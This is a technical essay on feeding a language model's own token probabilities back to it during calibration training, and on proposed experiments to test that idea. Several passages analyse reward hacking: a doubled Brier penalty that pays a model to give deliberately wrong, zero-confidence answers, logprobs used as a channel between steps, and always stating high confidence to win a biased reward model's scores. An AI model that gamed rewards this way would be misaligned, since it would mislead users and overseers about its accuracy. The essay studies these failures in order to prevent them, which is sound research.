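Suppose a developer trains a model with RLCR, the calibration reward described above, and asks it for the capital of Australia. The model writes "Sydney", to which it gave a probability of 0.40. The program records the token and adds its logprob, −0.92, to the model's next input. The model then states a confidence of 40%. A checker marks the answer wrong, so the reward is 0 − 0.4² = −0.16. The training algorithm then makes the response more probable if its reward was above average and less probable if it was below.

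The only new step is passing the logprob to the model. Training systems usually store it already because the weights may change between writing a response and learning from it. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA method, corrects for this change by multiplying each token's update by the ratio of its current probability to its stored one. If the probability of "Sydney" has risen from 0.40 to 0.50, the ratio is 1.25. *Know What You Know* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same logprobs to adjust the size of each update and reports almost no extra overhead. Some systems don't store logprobs. *ASymPO* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) avoids storing them because they have to match the right tokens, the right version of the weights and the numerical behavior of another program.

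The training algorithm should treat the logprob as a fixed observation, like a search result the model has read. This is a real choice, because the logprob depends on the weights and a search result doesn't. Let $y$ be the answer, $\ell$ its logprob, $c$ the stated confidence, $R$ the reward and $\pi$ the model's probabilities. The full update has three terms:

$$R\left[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)+\nabla\log\pi(c\mid x,y,\ell)+\frac{\partial\log\pi(c\mid x,y,\ell)}{\partial\ell}\,\nabla\ell\right].$$

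The first term changes how probable the answer is, and the second changes how the model responds to a given logprob. The third changes the answer's probability to change the logprob the model reads afterwards. Treating $\ell$ as fixed removes the third term. If the term were kept, the model could learn to use the answer's probability to pass information from one step to the next, and the logprob might then stop being good evidence about the answer.

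### Stale numbers

Many systems generate responses while updating the weights. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) calls this the standard way to scale such training. Hu and colleagues' responses came from weights about four to eight updates old. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) measures this staleness partly by how much the logprobs of a response's earlier tokens have changed since the model wrote them.

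The old number is the right one to keep for the probability input. If the model stated 40% after reading 0.40, and the program later replaced the 0.40 with 0.50, training would judge the statement as a response to a number the model never saw. But the program may have to store two values. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) points out that the ratio requires the probability from the distribution the sampler actually drew from, after any truncation. It is safer for the model to read the probability from before such alterations.

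If the logprobs lag a few updates behind the model, that probably matters little to a network that uses them as evidence. A gradual change in how they relate to accuracy over the whole run could matter more. If a probability of 0.90 corresponds to 80% accuracy early in training and 65% later, the model has to keep relearning that relationship. Using the base model's logprobs would avoid some of this, although their relationship to accuracy could also shift as the trained model's answers change.

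### What the reward pays for

If the reward depends only on correctness, a wrong answer earns 0 whether the model states 40% or 99% confidence, so training does not reward the model for basing its stated confidence on the logprob. The model could still learn to use the logprob in other ways that can raise accuracy, such as rechecking an improbable step before answering.

Tan, Lin and colleagues compared rewards on three small models in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026). Rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfidence. Adding a Brier term gave good calibration on the mathematics questions for which they plot calibration.

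A Brier term also rewards a model for telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose its answers are right 60% of the time. If it always states 0.6, its expected Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Now suppose the probability input lets the model separate its answers into two halves, one right 90% of the time and the other 30%. It can then state 0.9 for the first half and 0.3 for the second, for expected scores of 0.09 and 0.21, or 0.15 on average.

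| What the model can tell apart | What it states | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it is overconfident | always 0.95 | 0.36 |
| Nothing | always 0.6 | 0.24 |
| A rough split: 80% and 40% right | 0.8 or 0.4 | 0.20 |
| A sharper split: 90% and 30% right | 0.9 or 0.3 | 0.15 |

The input raises the reward by 0.09 for a model that starts in the second row. It raises it by 0.05 if the model can already make the rough split, and by nothing if the model can already make the sharper split and the logprobs add no further information. The gain shrinks because the input repeats more of what the model can already work out, which is the redundancy objection.

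The largest improvement in the table, 0.12, comes from lowering an inflated confidence to 0.6, so a model could earn much more reward early in training while ignoring the extra input.

Tan, Lin and colleagues also tested a version with the Brier penalty doubled. As with the logarithmic score, a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence can then earn a higher reward than an honest attempt. This happens whenever the model's best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. On a version of HotpotQA with some of the source text removed, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with this reward got 9.6% of the hardest questions right, compared with 21.0% with the correctness reward. On the easiest questions it got 53.0% right, compared with 62.7%. It got almost everything wrong on one set of mathematics problems but was unaffected on another. The probability input might help the model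 identify more precisely when a deliberately wrong answer would earn more. Keeping the penalty at its original weight removes the incentive.

### How the algorithm can distort the reward

Even a well-designed reward can lose its effect inside the training algorithm. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division pushes models toward overconfidence when they predict uncertain outcomes.

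Suppose two responses predict an event that happens 60% of the time, one with 80% confidence and the other with 95%. If the event happens, the penalties are 0.04 and 0.0025, so the 95% forecast wins by a small margin. If it doesn't, the penalties are 0.64 and 0.90, and the 95% forecast loses by seven times that margin. The 80% forecast therefore has the lower average penalty. But in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation turns every win into +1 and every loss into −1. Training then favors the 95% forecast because it wins 60% of the time.

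Leaving out the division restored calibration in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, also leaves it out and notes that the distortion can flatten or shift probabilities instead of sharpening them. The effect may differ for factual questions, because a group can contain both right and wrong answers.

*ConfClip* (2025) describes another problem with comparing responses within a group. If every response is wrong, the least confident one still gets the highest reward, and training makes that whole response more probable, including its wrong answer. *ConfClip* limits the size of the rewards. A developer could also apply the Brier term only to the tokens that state the confidence, and the correctness reward only to the other tokens. In a group of wrong answers, the answer tokens would then not contribute to the training update.

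### Reward models that prefer confidence

Many questions have no answer key, so RLHF uses a reward model, trained on human preferences, to score the responses. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested how stated confidence affects these scores in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, where one answer in each pair is known to be better, and added a random high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3).

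ArmoRM, a reward model built on Llama 3 8B, was strongly biased toward high stated confidence. Between two copies of the same good answer, it scored the confident copy higher 2,884 times and the other copy higher 89 times. For copies of the same bad answer, the counts were 2,598 and 374. It scored the worse answer higher in 8% of pairs when neither answer stated a confidence, and in 59% when the worse answer stated high confidence and the better one stated low confidence. A second model, Tulu 2, had a weaker bias in the same direction, with the rate rising from 25% to 36%.

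A model trained on ArmoRM's scores would get the highest reward by always stating high confidence, whatever its logprobs were. The probability input would then be useless for calibration, even if it were informative.

Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model further, on examples where high confidence is preferred for good answers and low confidence for bad ones. The other removes the confidence statement before scoring, then adds a bonus if the model was confident about an answer with an above-average score or doubtful about one with a below-average score. For Llama 3 8B with step-by-step reasoning, ordinary RLHF gave an average ECE of 0.298 over six datasets. The first remedy lowered it to 0.256 and the second to 0.208. But the average AUROC stayed between 0.57 and 0.58 in all three cases, so the models became less overconfident without getting better at telling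 right answers from wrong ones. The probability input is meant to improve that ability, though with these rewards the model would learn to predict the reward model's opinion, which isn't always correct.

### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

When a model reasons before answering, the logprob of the answer may be nearly useless as an input. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon study by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, sampled 64 responses to each question from three Qwen3 models before any further training. The questions were about common sense or whether a text was safe. In 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and dataset, the token stating the decision had a probability above 0.99.

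To find out why, the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that had led to the opposite decision. The model's decision flipped in 92% to 100% of cases, and the probability of the new decision was still close to 1. So the decision token mostly copies the conclusion of the reasoning, as the final number did in the mathematics experiments. Yaldiz and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning can't fix this, because the model gives hardly any responses with a moderate probability that training could reward.

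They therefore changed the training at that one token. An added loss pushes the decision's probability toward 1 if the decision is right, and pushes the probabilities toward an even spread over the options if it is wrong. The table shows their results averaged over three models and four datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1% | 0.182 |
| On the correct decisions, without reasoning | 83.2% | 0.063 |
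| GRPO with a correctness reward | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| GRPO with the added loss | 86.3% | 0.085 |

The new loss keeps GRPO's accuracy and removes about a third of its calibration error. It can't remove all of the error because the loss is lowest at a probability that is still too high. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the loss is lowest at 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Combining the probability input with the added loss might work well, because the loss would make the answer's logprob more informative and the input would give the model that logprob when it states its confidence.

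### Probabilities that stop varying

The remaining failures are inferences from related experiments. One is that training could make the model so certain of every token that the extra input hardly varies.

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more probable, so the model is less likely to try alternatives. Researchers call the resulting fall in entropy "entropy collapse". In a search agent described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 training steps. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (Jin, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports a more direct problem for the proposal. After Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO, the average logprobs of right and wrong responses had both risen and the gap between them had narrowed, which could make logprobs less useful for telling right responses from wrong ones.

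Some of this sharpening is harmless. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) attributes most of it to responses with high rewards, and a model that has become more accurate should also be more certain. The problem is the loss of the gap, which developers can reduce. Jin and colleagues added a small reward for entropy, which lessened both the overconfidence and the narrowing. In another run, they adjusted this reward to keep entropy near its original level, and accuracy on competition mathematics was higher than without the reward.

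They also changed GRPO's limit on how far a token's probability can rise before the algorithm stops pushing it up. The usual limit is 20%, so a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012, while one at 0.50 can reach 0.60. Raising the limit to 28% let rare tokens rise further and prevented the collapse. If the model's own logprobs still became uninformative, the base model's could be used instead.

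### Rewards for looking sure

A model might also learn to raise its own probabilities because doing so increases its reward. Some methods reward this on purpose. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses the negative of the average entropy as the reward, so the model is rewarded for being more certain, without an answer key. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared rewards based on a model's certainty or on agreement among its answers. All of them amplified the model's initial preferences. With every method, performance rose and then fell, and when it fell depended mostly on the model's initial knowledge.

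The probability input could produce a similar effect by accident. Suppose the model has learned to state high confidence when it receives high logprobs as input, and a reward model like ArmoRM gives higher scores to responses that state high confidence. Responses with high logprobs then get higher rewards, so training raises their logprobs further. Treating the logprob as a fixed observation doesn't prevent this, because the increase comes from the first term of the update, which reinforces the answer as usual.

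The best protection is a reward that depends on whether the answer is right. Under RLCR, a confident wrong answer gets a lower reward than a doubtful one, so the model gains nothing by raising the probability of wrong answers. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) offers some indirect support. It trained a model on answers chosen by majority vote among the model's own samples. Performance improved briefly, then fell sharply as more of the chosen answers became wrong. Removing the wrong answers from training kept performance stable, so the damage came mainly from rewarding mistaken beliefs. But a reward based on correctness protects least on open-ended questions, where no reliable check exists.

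### Confidence that feeds on itself

The input could also make the model increasingly certain within a single response. High probabilities for its last tokens could make it more certain of the next ones, which would then give it even higher probabilities as input. Llama already becomes more certain after unsurprising tokens, as described earlier, and exact logprobs might strengthen this effect.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether models become more confident when they see their own earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were more confident in an earlier answer, and more likely to keep it, when they could see it. This didn't happen when the answer appeared to come from another model. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026)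 predicted that stated confidence would rise as models built on their own answers over five turns, but mostly found no rise. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed. However, the samples were small, and confidence on factual questions started at 98% or more, which left almost no room for a rise.

The strength of a feedback loop determines how much confidence grows. If each increase in confidence causes a further increase a tenth as large, the total increase is 1/(1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.11 times the original. If the fraction is nine tenths, the total is ten times the original, and if it is 1 or more, confidence grows until the probabilities can't rise any further. Random sampling can also interrupt such loops by drawing an improbable token. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) reports this for a small simulated model with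 a built-in bias toward repeating its earlier choices. The model's confidence in a choice grew with each repetition, but sampling often broke the repetition before confidence had risen much.

Training on whole responses with a Brier term should also discourage a strong loop, because a model that became certain through the loop would lose reward whenever it was wrong. It wouldn't discourage a loop that appears only in conversations longer than those used in training.

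### When the input is missing or different

A model that has learned to rely on its logprobs may have to work without them, for example if another company runs it with software that doesn't pass them back. If that software fills in zeros instead of marking the input as missing, the model would treat every token as certain and might state very high confidence in all its answers.

Blanking the input in some training examples, as developers of diffusion models do, would prepare the model to work without it. In the example with the Brier scores, the model would learn to state 0.9 or 0.3 when it has the logprobs and 0.6 when it doesn't. Without the input, it would lose discrimination but stay calibrated.

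Slightly wrong numbers are harder to notice than missing ones. The same weights can give different probabilities in different software, because the programs round and add numbers differently. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the logprobs from a text-generation program with those from the program that trains the model. The average difference was small, but the largest in a batch could be close to 1.0, enough to turn a probability of 0.40 into 0.15. These differences alone made some training runs collapse, because the algorithm was adjusting slightly different probabilities from the ones that had generated the text. A network that reads many logprobs as evidence should tolerate a few bad ones better than the training algorithm does. Adding small random errors to the input during training would probably make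 it even more tolerant.

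## How could the idea be tested?

A laboratory with a few graphics processors could test the proposal on an open model of about 8 billion parameters, such as Qwen3-8B. The version of the test that needs the least compute uses a fixed set of answers. The model answers 10,000 trivia questions once, a program records the logprob and entropy at every answer token, and a checker marks each answer right or wrong. The laboratory then uses 2,000 of these answers to train copies of the model only to state a confidence after each answer, and tests the copies on the other 8,000. Since every copy rates the same answers, no copy can score higher by answering more questions correctly.

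The squared-error loss from *ConfTuner* would suit this training. At the speed *ConfTuner* reports, 25 runs would take under two hours. The proposal also concerns training that changes the answers, so a second stage should repeat the main comparisons with RLCR.

### Five versions of the input

The copies would differ only in the numbers they receive. All would receive them through the added-vector design, with the same questions, training steps and number of new weights.

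| Arm | Numbers attached to the answer | What a comparison with the true logprobs isolates |
|---|---|---|
| No extra input | None | The total effect of the input |
| True logprobs | The model's own, recorded as it wrote | – |
| Shuffled logprobs | The model's own, from a different answer of the same length | Information about this answer, apart from side effects of adding numbers |
| Another model's logprobs | A similar model's, for the same answer | Whether the numbers have to be the model's own |
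| Base model's logprobs | The base model's, for the same answer | Whether later training made the signal worse |

The shuffled arm matters because extra weights and inputs can change how a network trains even if the inputs are meaningless. A stricter version swaps logprobs between two answers to the same question, so the numbers still reflect how hard the question is but not how good the particular answer is.

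The comparison with another model is harder to interpret. Suppose the model wrote "Sydney" with a probability of 0.40, and another model that knows Australia's capital gives the same word 0.02. The 0.02 is excellent evidence of an error, but it comes from the other model's knowledge. If the other model's probabilities work better, that is a reason to consult another model, not to feed back a model's own probabilities. The laboratory should therefore choose two models of similar accuracy and test each with its own probabilities and with the other's. If one model's probabilities work better for both, that model is simply better at judging answers. If each model does best with its own probabilities, they probably contain information specific to that model.

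A real advantage of a model's own token probabilities over another model's could also be hard to detect. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal states before it answered, to predict whether it would be right. Across all questions, another model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so predicting one model's success largely predicted the other's. On factual questions where only one model was right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, but they had none in mathematics.

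The laboratory should report results for such questions separately, but they probably exaggerate the advantage, because when exactly one model is right, any signal that tracks the other model's success predicts the wrong result. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two models of about 70 billion parameters to predict their own and each other's correctness, and found little sign of privileged self-knowledge.

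### A rival outside the model

The hardest rival is a small calibrator that takes the confidence stated by the copy without extra input and combines it with the logprobs that the other copy receives. A logistic regression would do:

$$\log\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = a + b_1\log\frac{c}{1-c} + b_2\,\bar\ell + b_3\,\ell_{\min} + b_4 H_1.$$

Here $\hat c$ is the corrected confidence, $c$ the stated confidence, $\bar\ell$ the average logprob of the answer's tokens, $\ell_{\min}$ the lowest logprob, and $H_1$ the entropy at the first token that carries content. The laboratory fits the five constants on the 2,000 training questions.

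The method is old and works well. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020), Jiang, Araki and colleagues gave decision trees a model's answer probability, the entropy over candidate answers, the lengths of the question and answer, and a measure of how unusual the question's wording was. The trees improved calibration for the language models of the time. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026), combinations of confidence signals beat any one signal on both AUROC and calibration. Token probability alone had the lowest AUROC.

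If the calibrator does as well as the copy with true logprobs, users can get a good confidence score without the model receiving its logprobs. The input could then help only with things the calibrator can't do, such as rechecking a doubtful name or wording a sentence more cautiously. The laboratory could test this by letting the model keep, replace or withdraw its answer, and comparing the results with those of a program that withdraws every answer whose $\hat c$ is below a cutoff.

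A competing method that reads the model's internal states might do even better. In *When Words Fall Short* (2026), an estimator of this kind had a higher AUROC than the confidence a model had been trained with reinforcement learning to state. The difference was 0.161 on familiar tasks and 0.078 on unfamiliar ones.

### Reading an instrument or knowing oneself

Outperforming all these alternatives would show that the model gives better confidence estimates, but not that it has better self-knowledge. Song and colleagues give the example of someone who learns from a thermometer that they have a fever, when anyone else could read the thermometer too. Similarly, a model that reads its own logprobs is using information that others could also read.

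To test this, the laboratory can train a second model to judge the first model's answers, giving it the question, the answer and the logprobs. Unlike the logistic regression, the second model can distinguish an improbable name from an improbable adjective. If it judges the answers as accurately as the first model does, the benefit comes from combining the text with the logprobs, and the first model has no privileged access.

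The next test withholds the logprobs from the trained copy, which requires blanking them in half of the training examples. If the trained copy then does no better than the copy that never had logprobs, its advantage came only from reading them. If it keeps some of its advantage, training with logprobs probably helped the network make better use of signals it already had. The laboratory could also leave the input blank and ask the model how probable its answer had been when it wrote it. If the model's reply is more accurate than the outside observer's estimate from the same text, that would be evidence of self-knowledge.

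Researchers can test how much the model relies on the displayed probabilities by showing it false ones. The program displays 0.99 for answers that the model wrote with a probability of about 0.40 and records how much the model's stated confidence rises. A model that only reads the display should follow false values as readily as true ones, whereas one that also has its own estimate of the probability could discount them. Researchers can also ask the model whether the displayed numbers are genuine. They should ask the outside observer the same question, because 0.99 for an obscure name may look suspicious to any reader.

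Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, did something similar with four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. The models solved mathematics problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was still 95% or more, and it barely distinguished wrong steps from correct ones (an AUROC of 0.500 to 0.561). When the stated confidence at the wrong step was changed to 10%, the models corrected the error more often than when it was changed to 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points. But inserting doubt after correct steps made the models discard valid work, which lowered the share of problems solved by up to 22.8 points.

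These figures looked like the models' own statements, not measured probabilities, and the models had no training in using them. The models could still often repair a mistake once something pointed to it, which is encouraging, but they also often acted on false doubt, which shows the danger of a noisy signal.

### How measurement can mislead

Two studies from 2026 show that the result could depend on how the laboratory measures confidence. In one, the Kim and Kang study described earlier, token probabilities ranked the same answers far worse when recalculated after the question alone. This change of prompt reversed which signal had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset (734 to 1,155 questions each), counting only reversals too large to be noise. It also reversed which had the better ECE in 8 combinations.

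Most of this came from the instruction to give only a short answer. Stated confidence had the better AUROC after the bare question, but adding that instruction alone put the token probabilities ahead by 0.019. The same answers had an average token probability of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had produced them, so a correction fitted with one prompt didn't work with the other.

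The laboratory should therefore give the other model and the base model the same full prompt before they score the answer. It should also choose the rule for marking answers before the experiment starts. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, accuracy on three of the datasets fell from 49% to 39%, although the answers hadn't changed.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values on 872 film-review sentences, and more than half were exactly 95%. A system that rejects the least confident answers then has few cutoffs to choose from. One cutoff rejected 23.6% of the answers, and the remaining answers were 97.9% accurate. The next available cutoff rejected 39.7% and raised accuracy to 98.7%.

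A common measure averages accuracy over all rejection rates. Many researchers calculate it by drawing straight lines between the points for the available cutoffs, which includes rejection rates that no cutoff can produce. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend using steps instead. The table shows how switching to steps changed the scores and ranks of five methods, averaged over four classification datasets.

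| Source of confidence | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence, with two guesses | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Clustered values could also distort the proposed experiment. A copy that reads logprobs might state more varied numbers and so have fewer ties, while the few numbers that the copy without them usually states might hide useful information about its uncertainty. Merdjanovska and colleagues suggest averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. This raised the number of distinct values on the film reviews from 8 to 630, and the average AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670. The laboratory should read every copy's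 confidence this way. Real improvements can still show up, as when Wang and colleagues read confidence from digit probabilities and CalibSFT raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.836 to 0.877.

### Measures and unfamiliar tasks

The laboratory should use AUROC as the main measure, for the reasons given at the start, and also report the Brier score and ECE. In the second stage, it should report accuracy too, since RLCR could change it.

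A model trained on trivia might learn to trust its logprobs too much on other tasks, and testing it only on trivia would favor the input by missing this problem. The tests should include short questions about obscure facts, where the logprobs should help, as well as TruthfulQA and mathematics with written working, where high probabilities can mislead. They should also include the original trivia questions with a differently worded prompt.

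### How many questions?

Suppose the input raises AUROC from 0.70 to 0.72. The calculation below uses a standard approximation for continuous scores, which Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*. It gives $n$, the number of right answers needed, with an equal number of wrong ones:

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\bigl(V_1+V_2-2r\sqrt{V_1V_2}\bigr)}{\delta^2}, \qquad V = \frac{A}{2-A}+\frac{2A^2}{1+A}-2A^2.$$

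$A$ is the AUROC, $V$ measures how noisy its estimate is, and $\delta$ is the difference to detect. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. $r$ is the correlation between the two copies' AUROC estimates, which arises because both copies rate the same answers. For AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.72, $V$ is 0.135 and 0.128.

| Assumed correlation $r$ | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
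|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 7,200 |
| 0.5 | 2,600 | 2,600 | 5,200 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a test with 1,000 questions could reliably detect only differences of about 0.045 or larger. Many datasets in this field have about that many questions.

For the Brier score, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analyzing the difference between two models on each question. If $s$ is the standard deviation of those differences, the number of questions is

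$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 s^2}{\delta^2}.$$

Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 800 questions if $s = 0.2$ and about 1,800 if $s = 0.3$. The value 0.2 is a guess until a pilot run measures $s$. But 0.02 is a much larger improvement in Brier score than in AUROC. If a perfectly calibrated model is right 60% of the time and the evidence behind its confidence is normally distributed, raising its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.72 lowers its Brier score by only about 0.006. Detecting that with $s = 0.2$ would take about 8,700 questions.

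Testing several comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. With five comparisons, each tested at a 1% threshold, the number of questions needed rises from 5,200 to about 7,700. The 8,000 test questions would be enough if about half the answers are right. *evalci* (2026), an open Python library, can correct for multiple comparisons.

These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Several questions about the same passage, or several wordings of one question, provide less information than the same number of independent questions. In one of Miller's examples, accounting for this tripled the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

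Results also vary with the random seed used in training, and adding more questions doesn't reduce that variation. The laboratory should therefore train each arm about five times with different seeds. If AUROC varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 0.006 from this variation alone, which is small enough to detect a difference of 0.02. With one run per arm, the standard error would be 0.014, and a difference of 0.02 might be hard to distinguish from chance.
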